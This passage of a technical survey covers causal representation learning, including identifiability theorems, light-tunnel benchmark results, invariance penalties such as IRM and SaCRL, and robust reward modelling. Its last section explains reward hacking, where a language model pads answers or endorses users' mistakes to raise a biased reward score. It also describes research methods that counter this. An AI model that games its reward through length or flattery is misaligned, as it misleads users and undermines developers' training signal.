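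A theorem by Yao and colleagues (2024) generalises this. It assumes the factors have a smooth joint distribution with positive density almost everywhere. Without a condition like this, the light could determine the pendulum's angle exactly, and no method could tell them apart. The theorem also assumes each view is a smooth, invertible function of its own subset of the factors. Under these assumptions, the data identify the block of factors that a set of views shares, and the learned block contains no information about the other factors.

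The theorem does not guarantee that the factors within a block can be separated. If two camera views both depend on the light and the pendulum, their shared block contains both factors, which may be mixed by a rotation or a nonlinear transformation. Separating them requires another view that depends on only one of them.

### Time series with known interventions

CITRIS, a 2022 method by Lippe and colleagues, identifies causal factors from a video and a record of when someone intervened on which factor. The record doesn't include the factor's new value. If someone moved the light to a random position at certain steps, the variables for the light are the ones that can no longer be predicted from the previous frame at exactly those steps.

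CITRIS assumes that each state depends only on the one before it, that the transition rules stay the same over time, and that no factor affects another within a single step. It allows noise in the images. Under its conditions, each factor gets its own group of latent variables, which captures the part of the factor that interventions influence, up to an invertible transformation within the group.

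*TRACE* (2026) uses differences between domains in how the factors change over time, instead of the record of interventions. It recovers the factors up to their order and a reshaping of each one. Its condition for recovery fails if a factor does not depend on the past, or if the noise is normally distributed with the same variance in every domain.

### Factors with a hidden common cause

Buchholz and colleagues' theorem assumes independent noise terms, which rules out hidden confounders such as the time of day in the pendulum pictures. The theorem on views still holds when there are hidden confounders, because it applies to any smooth joint distribution that meets its density condition.

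Environments that rescale the factors can also help. Suppose the hidden cause gives Z₁ and Z₂ a correlation of 0.64, and a second environment doubles Z₂. Their correlation stays at 0.64, because rescaling a variable doesn't change its correlations. The correlation between the mixtures W₁ and W₂, however, rises from 0 to 0.70. The rule is then to choose variables whose correlation is the same in every environment, whatever its value.

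Two environments are not enough for normally distributed factors, because some other mixtures also keep a constant correlation. The theorem in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) requires linear mixing and (n+3 choose 4) sufficiently different environments for n factors, which is 5 environments for two factors and 70 for five. A variable's sign may still be ambiguous from one environment to the next, unless the scaling of all the factors has the same sign within each environment.

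Xu and colleagues also use a condition for cases where each sample involves only some of the factors. For every factor, the samples that lack it must together involve all the others. The factors may depend on each other in any way, but the mixing must again be linear.

Latent blocks can also be recovered up to the relabelling and reshaping that McCormick describes for proxies. This is possible when the measurements come in known groups, such as a set of thermometers and a set of microphones, and each group responds only to its own block and determines it exactly. The result holds whatever hidden causes the blocks share. Photographs do not come grouped like this, because nobody knows in advance which pixels depend on which factor.

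### How much ambiguity is acceptable

A confounder recovered on a distorted scale still works for back-door adjustment, because the sum over c is the same whether the places are called farm and beach or 7 and 3. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* makes this point for invertible transformations in general, and adds that several confounders can stay mixed together as long as the block as a whole loses no information and contains the right variables.

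Estimating an average effect on a latent outcome requires a direct measurement of the outcome or some other information that fixes its scale. For example, if a treatment raises the true outcome from 1 to 2, a representation that has learned the cube of the outcome will show a rise from 1 to 8.

### The light tunnel

Researchers have tested most of these theorems on data they generated to satisfy the assumptions. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed found that most experiments with real images use the celebrity photographs, for which the usual causal graphs are doubtful. Gamella and colleagues wanted real measurements with known causes, so they used a light tunnel, a small enclosed optical experiment. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera, and sensors along the way measure the light.

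A computer sets five inputs, which are the factors to recover: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B) and the angles of the two filters (θ₁ and θ₂). Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to LED brightness until the camera overexposes. The filters multiply the light by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so most of it passes when they are aligned and almost none when they are at right angles. The system is simple enough for a small neural network to produce realistic images from the five inputs. Gamella and colleagues argue that any method meant for general use should work on it.

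They tried one method from each family on the real data and on data from a simulator, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise. To avoid blaming a method for their own mistakes, they kept to the original code where they could and first tested it on synthetic data like those in the original papers. They ran each method from five random starts. The scores below come from the corrected version of their paper.

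| Method and measure | Ideal | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional: mean correlation coefficient with the true factors | 1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Interventional: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: average R² of a factor predicted from its own group | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CITRIS: highest R² of a factor predicted from another group | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

### The interventional method

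The interventional method received 60,000 images, a sixth from a linear SCM with normal noise and the rest from five environments that each shifted the mean of one factor. It recovered the factors fairly well from the simulated images, but its five runs on the real images gave very different graphs. The scoring was also generous, because it set the number of arrows in each estimated graph to the true number.

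Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise. Its theorem assumes a deterministic mixing function, and the method depends on detecting interventions in the latent space, which is statistically delicate. This explanation is reasonable, but the simulator may also miss fine details of the real images, such as the effects of the camera's lens and processor. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the noise explanation directly. In early trials, the method also failed whenever the noise terms in the SCM had a nonzero mean.

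### The multi-view method

The multi-view method paired the camera image with three other views: sensor readings that depend only on the colours, readings of θ₁, and readings of θ₂. The learned block for each pair should predict the shared factors with an R² near 1 and the remaining factors clearly less well. Gamella and colleagues also told the program which parts of its encodings each pair of views should share.

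The method recovered the colours as a block but not the angles. For the two pairs with an angle reading, the R² of the shared angle was barely higher than that of the factors that should have been absent. Simulated images gave similar results, so noise cannot be the main reason the angles were not recovered.

The researchers suspect that the angles affect the images too faintly, whereas the camera records red, green and blue in separate channels. The dimming formula supports this, because turning both filters by 10 degrees leaves θ₁ − θ₂ unchanged, so a program can't work out either angle from the dimming alone. It has to use subtler cues, perhaps reflections from the filters' frames. Gamella and colleagues checked that the images contain information about the angles, so the task was not impossible.

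A small gap in R² is weak evidence of mixing when the factors are correlated, as they were here. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* shows this with three correlated factors and representations that were meant to encode only the first:

| Representation | R², factor 1 | R², factor 2 | R², factor 3 | Wrong test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Deliberately mixed with factors 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

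Judged by R², the mixed representation seems to contain less of the unwanted factors than the correct one does. The last column shows T-MEX, a measure the paper proposes. For each factor, it tests whether the representation still depends on that factor once the others are known, then counts the results that differ from those expected. In the same experiment, this count tracked the error in an estimated causal effect much more closely than R² did. Gamella and colleagues allowed for correlation when they interpreted their scores, but a test of this kind would distinguish correlation from mixing. It could not change the result for θ₂, which the model failed to recover even though one of its two views measured that angle almost perfectly.

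### CITRIS

For CITRIS, the researchers ran the tunnel for 100,000 steps. The brightness of red and θ₁ drifted randomly, while green's brightness moved towards red's and blue's moved towards green's. The second filter turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red and away from it otherwise. On 70% of the steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value. The researchers gave CITRIS a record of which input was set.

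The final test used 1,000 new measurements with independently chosen inputs, so an R² of 0.62 for the wrong group cannot come from correlation between the factors. For at least some factors, latent variables outside the assigned group contained a good deal of information about the factor.

Noise is an unconvincing explanation for the failure, because the theory behind CITRIS allows for it and the method also failed on the simulated data. Gamella and colleagues suggest that one of the method's many interacting parts, such as the image encoder, may have failed and disrupted the rest, but they did not find the cause. They skipped a step that uses the true factors to choose the best model, because these would be unknown in practice. Scores recorded during training showed no sign that skipping it mattered. Doubling the training time, matching the number of latent variables to the number of factors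 and fixing the groups in advance did not help. They propose trying a simpler task with only the three colours.

### Limits of the test

The tunnel tests only the assumptions about the mixing function. The researchers chose how the inputs influenced one another, so the experiment cannot show whether, for instance, a linear SCM is realistic for factors in nature. They also picked methods partly because code was available, and one method may not represent its whole family.

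None of these results contradicts a theorem. The theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, while these programs had at most 100,000 observations and searched for a good fit by gradient training. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024), the outcome of this search varied widely between runs of the interventional method on computer-drawn images, with a mean correlation coefficient of 0.98 in one run and 0.49 in another. In the poor runs, the reconstruction error had not settled, which a user could notice without knowing the true factors.

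Gamella and colleagues consider failure in the tunnel informative but success inconclusive, because real applications are harder. They think the field now needs reliable implementations at least as much as weaker assumptions.

### Later benchmarks and uses of the tunnel

*CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated scenes with known factors, from single objects to several interacting agents. Every method it tested had an average mean correlation coefficient below 0.6 on scenes that did not fully meet the method's assumptions. A model trained on labels was nearly perfect on three of the still scenes, according to MBZUAI's article *Causality meets reality*. The images therefore contained the necessary information, and the encoders could extract it.

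Two papers from autumn 2026 use the light tunnel for other tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) takes data from the same release and predicts how a light sensor responds to the red LEDs when the filter angles are hidden. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trains classifiers in two environments and tests them in a third. Both papers start with named measurements, so their results do not show whether newer methods can recover the five inputs from images.

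### Block disentanglement

Acartürk and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take a different approach to the gap between theory and practice. Instead of asking for every factor separately, they ask for the active block, which is the set of all factors that at least one intervention affects. The interventions may hit several unknown factors at once and need not cut the factors' links to their parents. Their theorem has two main conditions:

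- Every parent of a factor in the block must also be in the block.
- The changes that the interventions make to the gradient of the log-density must together span all the directions of the block. This takes at least as many environments as the block has factors.

In the pendulum scene, interventions on the light and the pendulum can meet both conditions, because neither factor has a parent. The theorem then implies that these two factors can be separated, as a block, from the shadow. Interventions on the shadow alone violate the first condition, because the shadow's parents are outside the block being intervened on.

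The theorem also assumes independent samples, a known number of factors, an invertible and noiseless mixing function, and an autoencoder that reconstructs the images perfectly. It guarantees that the learned block is an invertible function of the true one, so the factors inside the block may still be mixed in any invertible way.

The experiments used simulated pictures of a robot arm from two camera positions, and the factors were the angles of its six joints. In the easier experiment, Acartürk and colleagues met the strict conditions of the older theorems, with a matched pair of interventions for every joint, and tried to recover each angle separately. They compared their method with RoboPEPP, a system that learns from labelled joint angles. The table gives typical errors in degrees, calculated as the square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

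| Method | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, no angle labels in training | 17 | 7 | 27 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| RoboPEPP, 1% of the labels | 21 | 11 | 28 | 13 | 29 | 26 |
| RoboPEPP, 5% of the labels | 16 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| RoboPEPP, all the labels | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The new method beat RoboPEPP trained with 1% of the labels on every joint, and on three of the six joints it did about as well as RoboPEPP trained with 5%, or roughly 6,500 labelled poses. This is a success for recovery from images, though errors of 25 degrees or more on two joints would be too large for many uses. The method also relied on someone controlling each joint's distribution separately, and the evaluation used 1,000 samples with known angles to set the scale of each learned variable.

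The harder experiment used videos of the moving arm and violated most of the theorem's conditions. Successive frames were similar, interventions aimed at one joint also moved others, and the representation had more latent variables than there were joints. The researchers reserved some latent variables for the active block and penalised signs of the interventions in the rest. With 32 latent variables, the penalty raised the reserved variables' R² for predicting the joint angles from 0.23 to 0.61 and lowered the whole representation's R² from 0.77 to 0.67.

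The penalty clearly gathers information about the joints into the reserved variables. But this R² measures only how much of that information the variables contain. It doesn't measure whether they also contain unrelated information, which would violate block disentanglement, or whether any joint is represented separately from the others. Lighting, background and camera positions were fixed, so only the arm's pose varied in the pictures. The pictures also came from a simulator, so neither experiment tested the method with the sensor noise that Gamella and colleagues blame for the interventional method's failure in the light tunnel.

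## Classifiers that hold up when correlations change

A classifier only has to predict the label without relying on spurious factors, which is a narrower task than recovering every causal factor from an image or a text. A causal graph helps because it implies a statistical condition on the predictions, and training can penalise a classifier for violating it.

### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often test a text classifier by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. For example, a program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of stress test into a definition. Let Z be the spurious factor and X(z) the input as it would have been if Z had been z and nothing else had changed. A predictor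 f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

This means that f uses only X⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect.

Ordinary data cannot confirm this invariance, because each review exists in only one version. Writing a second version is easy if it only means swapping "Mexican" for "Indian", but it is hard to reverse the sentiment of a whole review while keeping everything else the same. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data that records Z. This consequence depends on the causal graph.

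### Why the condition depends on the graph

If a predictor uses only X⊥, its predictions can be correlated with Z only through an open path between X⊥ and Z.

In the cow photographs, the label causes the input. The animal's shape is part of X⊥, grass is Z, and the path between them is shape ← cow ← place → grass. This path is open, so even a perfect shape detector fires more often in pictures with grass. Holding the label fixed blocks the path, so the predictions must be independent of Z given Y.

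The causal direction is reversed in the earlier example of predicting whether readers find a product review helpful, because readers vote after reading the text. The type of product affects both the tone and the votes. The path from a review's detail to its tone is detail → votes ← product → tone. Votes are a collider, so the path is closed unless we hold the votes fixed. The predictions must therefore be independent of Z overall.

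If selection links tone to votes instead, the path is detail → votes → S ← tone, where S records whether the review entered the data. The path is open because every review in the data has the same value of S, and holding the votes fixed closes it. The predictions must then be independent of Z given Y, as in the first case. This holds only if the association is purely spurious, meaning that once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the votes.

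Fairness researchers use the same two conditions. If Z is sex or race, overall independence is called demographic parity, and independence given the label is called equalized odds.

### What the wrong condition costs

Suppose a shape detector fires for 90% of cows and 10% of other scenes, whether or not there is grass. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 370 of the 500 with grass contain a cow, as do 130 of the 500 without. The detector therefore fires for 346 of the photographs with grass and 154 of those without. It meets the correct condition because it fires for 90% of cows in both groups. It also classifies 90% of the photographs correctly.

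If training imposes overall independence, the classifier must answer "cow" equally often with and without grass. A classifier that uses only the shape detector can meet this condition only by ignoring the detector's output, which lowers its accuracy to 50%. If it can also use grass, the best possible accuracy is 72%. One way to reach this is to answer "cow" for all 154 detections without grass but only 154 of the 346 with grass. Adding grass to a picture with a detected cow would then lower the chance that the classifier answers "cow" from 100% to 45%. The wrong condition therefore discards useful shape information and makes the classifier depend on grass.

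The opposite mistake can also happen with the reviews. Suppose half of the reviews are detailed, half are about books, and the two properties are independent. A review is cheerful exactly when it is about a book. Readers find a review helpful with probability 0.9 if it is both detailed and about a book, 0.5 if it is only one of these, and 0.1 if it is neither. Half of the cheerful reviews are detailed, and so are half of the others. Among helpful reviews, however, 64% of the cheerful ones are detailed, compared with 83% of the others. A penalty that holds the label fixed would therefore discourage the model from using detail, which is the correct feature.

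### The penalty and the tests on text

To measure a violation, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. If a and a′ are predictions from one group, and b and b′ are predictions from another,

MMD² = E[k(a,a′)] + E[k(b,b′)] − 2E[k(a,b)]

where k is a similarity score that is high for nearby values. The MMD is positive when predictions resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. For a Z with two values, the marginal penalty is the MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty calculates this separately for each label and adds the results. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times one of these penalties, estimated on each batch of data. The weight λ sets the strength of the constraint.

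The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In the first experiment, the label was the review score, which causes the text. They added an artificial spurious factor by altering "the" and "a" according to a random variable Z, such as by writing "thexxxxx" when Z was 1, and made Z agree with the label in 30% of the training reviews. They then switched the altered words in the test reviews and measured how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty, which is correct for this graph, reduced this rate to 1.4%. The best rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties badly reduced accuracy.

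In the second experiment, the spurious factor was sentiment, with star ratings as a proxy. The two tasks were to predict helpfulness votes, which the text causes, and whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which affects the text. The stress test swapped positive and negative adjectives. The correct penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the clothing task.

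The correct penalty also gave the best accuracy when the researchers changed the association between sentiment and the label, though it lost some accuracy on data like the training set. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance when they strongly reversed the association.

A further test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. Contradictions in MNLI often contain words such as "not" because of how people wrote the sentences. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and it reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer every time.

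A classifier can meet the condition without being counterfactually invariant. If changing Z flips as many predictions from "cow" to "no cow" as from "no cow" to "cow", the distributions still match even though individual predictions change. The method also needs a record of Z or a good proxy, so someone must have thought of the spurious factor beforehand.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor on new data, provided that only the spurious association changes while the causal relationships and label frequencies stay the same. When the text causes the label, the result also requires that the association be purely spurious and that the effect of any confounder simply add to that of X⊥. A predictor that is not invariant may still do better. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more useful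 reviews, but an invariant predictor has to ignore the extra length because enthusiasm caused it.

### Invariance across environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method, usually called IRM, that uses several training environments instead of a record of Z. It looks for a representation Φ for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average label given Φ(X) must be the same in every environment.

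The standard test is Colored MNIST, in which a classifier must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the original version, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. Its colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A classifier that uses colour needs different confidence levels in the two training environments, while one that uses shape does not, so IRM should produce a classifier that uses shape. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data, so it produces a classifier that uses colour and is wrong on 90% of the test pictures.

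Finding the exact solution is impractical, so most researchers use a version called IRMv1, which minimises

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the predictions. The derivative is zero if no small change in w would reduce R_e.

Checking only the scale is a much weaker requirement than exact IRM, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). Their example has two yes-or-no features standing for shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where colour agrees only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the version that checks only the scale.

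The scale condition gives one equation per environment. A predictor that is more confident when shape and colour agree than when they disagree has two confidence levels to adjust, so with two environments it can satisfy both equations and still use colour. More environments of the same kind would not help, because both sides of the equation change linearly with the reliability of colour, so a predictor that satisfies the equation at two values of that reliability satisfies it at all of them.

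Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found other ways IRM can fail, even with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have a relationship that varies by environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only the varying features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training loss than the correct one. Photographs may have thousands of varying features, but most data sets have only a few environments.

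For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is almost indistinguishable from the correct one on the training environments and incurs almost no IRM penalty. Far from those environments, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and its accuracy is almost zero if the varying correlations are reversed. The same problems affect several alternatives to IRM, including methods that penalise differences in loss between environments.

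### Ordinary training on shared benchmarks

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test of nine methods on seven datasets, because earlier papers had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them is difficult because the new environment, where the choice matters, is unavailable during training.

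Tests on language gave similar results. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. They also report that on MNLI, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when researchers built the environments to differ in how common a known bias was. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that IRM's performance also depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is.

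*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments in the shared benchmarks are poorly separated and that CLIP, a large model trained on images with text, already does well on these benchmarks without further training. CLIP may do well because its training data included similar or identical pictures, a problem that also affected the photographs in PACS.

### Planted correlations and unforeseen shifts

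Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM in November 2026 on correlations planted in text. They used three mechanisms (a label that produces a feature, a confounder, and selection) on three data sets, and reversed each correlation in the test data. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training set, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ordinary training.

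They also tried two more realistic settings. In one, they used short biographies, where gender predicts profession, and adjusted the strength of this association in training and reversed it in the test. In the other, they added actors' names to film reviews, usually putting Morgan Freeman in favourable reviews and Adam Sandler in unfavourable ones. The table compares some of these results with tests by Behnam and Wang on images from new sources or in new styles. Both groups kept the pre-trained network fixed. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

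| Data | Change in the test | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon book reviews | Planted word reversed | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Biographies, ten pairs of professions | Link with gender reversed | 43.4 | 78.8 |
| Film reviews | Actor's name absent, matching or misleading | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| PACS | New visual style | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| VLCS | New photo collection | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| OfficeHome | New visual style | 56.5 | 56.1 |

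IRM's large gains are in the first two rows, where the training environments differed in the strength of the same correlation that the researchers later reversed. The shape-classification test of cdVAE was similar, because a known link between colour and shape in training was missing from the test. A new visual style changes many features at once, including some that may never have varied across the training environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a spurious feature can look invariant if it does not vary across the environments. Sheth and colleagues draw a related distinction between correlation shift, in which the association between labels and surroundings changes, and diversity shift, in which the data come in a new style.

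Even a known correlation can be hard to remove when the feature carries meaning, as the actor names do. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6% and left overall accuracy below that of ordinary training.

The amount of training data matters too. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72.0% and ordinary training scored 69.0% on a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images. With 2,000 images, IRM scored 91.0% and ordinary training scored 90.0%. The paper suggests that invariance methods suit simple spurious signals that change strongly between environments, and that the subtler changes in DomainBed may not meet the conditions these methods need to succeed.

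Some other methods make the inputs from different environments look alike. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that this can align a spurious attribute, such as background or gender, and that some existing methods did worse than ordinary training. The paper's method avoids such matching and beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds. However, it uses a few unlabelled examples from the target environment, and the benchmark is built around a known correlation.

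### Choosing the invariance without knowing the graph

The right constraint depends on the causal graph, which is often unknown. SaCRL, which Behnam and Wang introduced in October 2026, tries to choose among the three canonical graphs during training. For each graph, it takes the quantity that should stay stable across environments and turns it into a condition on the representation φ(X). IRM aims for a version of the confounded-descendant condition, in which the environment adds no information about the label once φ(X) is known.

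The method works as follows:

1. Begin with ordinary training, so that the representation already predicts the label.
2. Measure how far the representation violates each condition. The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only when two variables are independent. For the two conditions that hold something fixed, first subtract what that variable predicts.
3. Give each graph a weight proportional to exp(−βV), where V is its violation, and add a penalty that favours reducing the violations with the largest weights.
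4. Train on the prediction error in the worst half of the environments plus this penalty. Gradually increase β, so that the choice of graph becomes more definite.
5. After training, report the graph with the smallest violation.

If three graphs have violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, the first has a weight of 0.35 when β is 1 and 0.98 when β is 50. Starting with a small β prevents the program from settling on one graph while its estimates are still noisy. In one experiment, choosing a single graph from the start reduced correct identifications from 89.0% to 79.5%.

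Behnam and Wang prove that, with enough data, the method finds the right graph if one of the three graphs holds, the environments differ in the required ways, and no independence arises by coincidence. The representation must also predict well, because a representation that gives every input the same code would satisfy all three conditions. On artificial data with three environments, the method chose correctly in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 samples. On five data sets simulated from published causal networks, it chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs, but none of these data sets had the anti-causal graph.

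The results on Colored MNIST are less convincing than they first appear. Behnam and Wang compared SaCRL with ordinary training, IRM, VREx (which penalises differences in loss between environments) and CIRCE (which imposes the anti-causal condition):

| Method | Accuracy with the colour link reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% |
| IRM | 21.3% |
| VREx | 24.3% |
| CIRCE | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | 45.2% |

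SaCRL has the highest score, but random guessing would give 50%. The method still depends on colour. It also had only two training environments, too few to identify the graph reliably.

They attribute IRM's low score to imposing the condition implied by the wrong graph. This is doubtful because the environments differ only in how colours are assigned. The shapes and the balance of labels should be the same in both, so a representation of shape meets all three conditions, including IRM's. CIRCE imposed the condition they consider correct, yet it did worst and was about as accurate as a classifier that uses only colour. The failures therefore probably come from the training rather than the choice of graph.

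The DomainBed results are better evidence about unforeseen shifts. SaCRL averaged 64.3% on PACS, 78.7% on VLCS and 59.6% on OfficeHome, 2 to 4 points above the best competing method on each. But the researchers chose the weight of its penalty using accuracy on the test environment, which would be unavailable in practice. Ordinary training has no such weight, so part of the gain may come from this selection. None of the three graphs fits PACS exactly, so the theorem cannot explain the improvement there.

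The pre-trained network also stayed fixed in these comparisons, although users often fine-tune it. Behnam and Wang tried fine-tuning once, with photographs as the unseen style in PACS. SaCRL then scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs leave little room for improvement because they resemble the pre-training data, so sketches would be a more informative test.

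## Reward models that ignore length and flattery

A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer from a language model. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that returns a single score r(x,y) for a prompt x and an answer y. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has chosen the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

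P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to people's actual choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

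If the answers people preferred were often longer, or often began by agreeing with the user, the reward model can learn to reward length and agreement. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers or endorsing users' mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Spurious features can do more damage here than in an ordinary classifier, which only labels the pictures people give it, because reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

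### A causal graph of preferences

Let Q be the factors that affect an answer's quality, such as correctness and relevance, and Z those that don't, such as length and flattery. Both affect the answer A, but only Q determines the preference L. A hidden cause U may affect both Q and Z. For instance, careful writers may give answers that are both more correct and longer. The arrows are Q ← U → Z, Q → A ← Z and Q → L. Length then predicts preference along the path length ← care → correctness → preference, even though padding an answer would not change anyone's choice.

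Holding quality fixed would block this path, but a reward model has only an imperfect measure of quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a model that observes length exactly and content with noise. The model gives length a positive weight even though length has no effect on preference.

The weight on length can be almost as large as the weight on measured content. Suppose content and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the strength of preference equals content, and the noise in measuring content has variance 1. The best linear prediction then gives measured content a weight of 0.39 and length a weight of 0.37. Leaving out length lowers the share of variance explained from 61% to 50%, so ordinary training will use length.

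The graph may also need an arrow from Z to L, because people may like length or flattery for its own sake. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes this arrow and treats it as a bias in the labels. Length is then a cause of the preference, and calling it spurious is a judgement about what the reward model ought to measure, which cannot be determined from preference data.

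*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) reviews evidence that people tend to choose longer answers, but also that some longer answers are better because they contain more information. In one study it cites, balancing the training pairs by length lowered a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers another confounder, the user's own objectives. A programmer, for example, may ask technical questions and also prefer short answers. The paper recommends collecting preferences through interventions that vary chosen factors, because passively gathered data may contain too few of the combinations needed to separate those factors.

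### Penalising a feature named in advance

Wang and colleagues adapt the penalty that Veitch and colleagues used to make text classifiers ignore a spurious factor. They sort the answers into bins by Z, such as ranges of length, and minimise

preference loss + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The sum runs over pairs of bins, and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy. An unconditional version compares the scores of all answers, while a conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

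To test the method on flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

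The researchers used the label to decide where to plant the phrase, so the phrase is an effect of the label. This may explain the difference because, as with the cow photographs, even a perfect judge then incurs the unconditional penalty but not the conditional one.

By the same argument, the conditional version should suit Wang and colleagues' tests on product and film reviews, where they filtered the data to link sentiment to a topic. It did best on shoe reviews, but on film reviews that mentioned the topic it averaged 57.6% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary model and 88.0% for the unconditional version. Choosing a condition that fits the graph therefore does not guarantee a good result.

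The planted phrase, "Yes, you are right," is also a weak test of flattery, because each prompt included the user's guess at the answer and the guess was always correct. The experiment measures whether the language model repeats a stock phrase, not whether it agrees with a false belief.

### Crome and rewritten answers

A penalty needs a list of spurious features, which may be incomplete. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the other side of the graph. Their method, Crome, asks a language model for a list of quality attributes, such as factual accuracy and clarity, and adds two kinds of training pairs:

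- **Quality pairs.** The language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
- **Neutral pairs.** Two existing answers appear under an unrelated question, with the label "tie". Neither answer is relevant, so differences in length or format should not matter.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal. Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence, and trains on them together with the original data.

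The neutral pairs also reuse the rewritten answers. This matters because a clearer answer is often longer, so quality pairs alone could train the model to reward length. But a model could score the neutral pairs correctly by detecting that both answers are irrelevant, and still reward length when answers are relevant.

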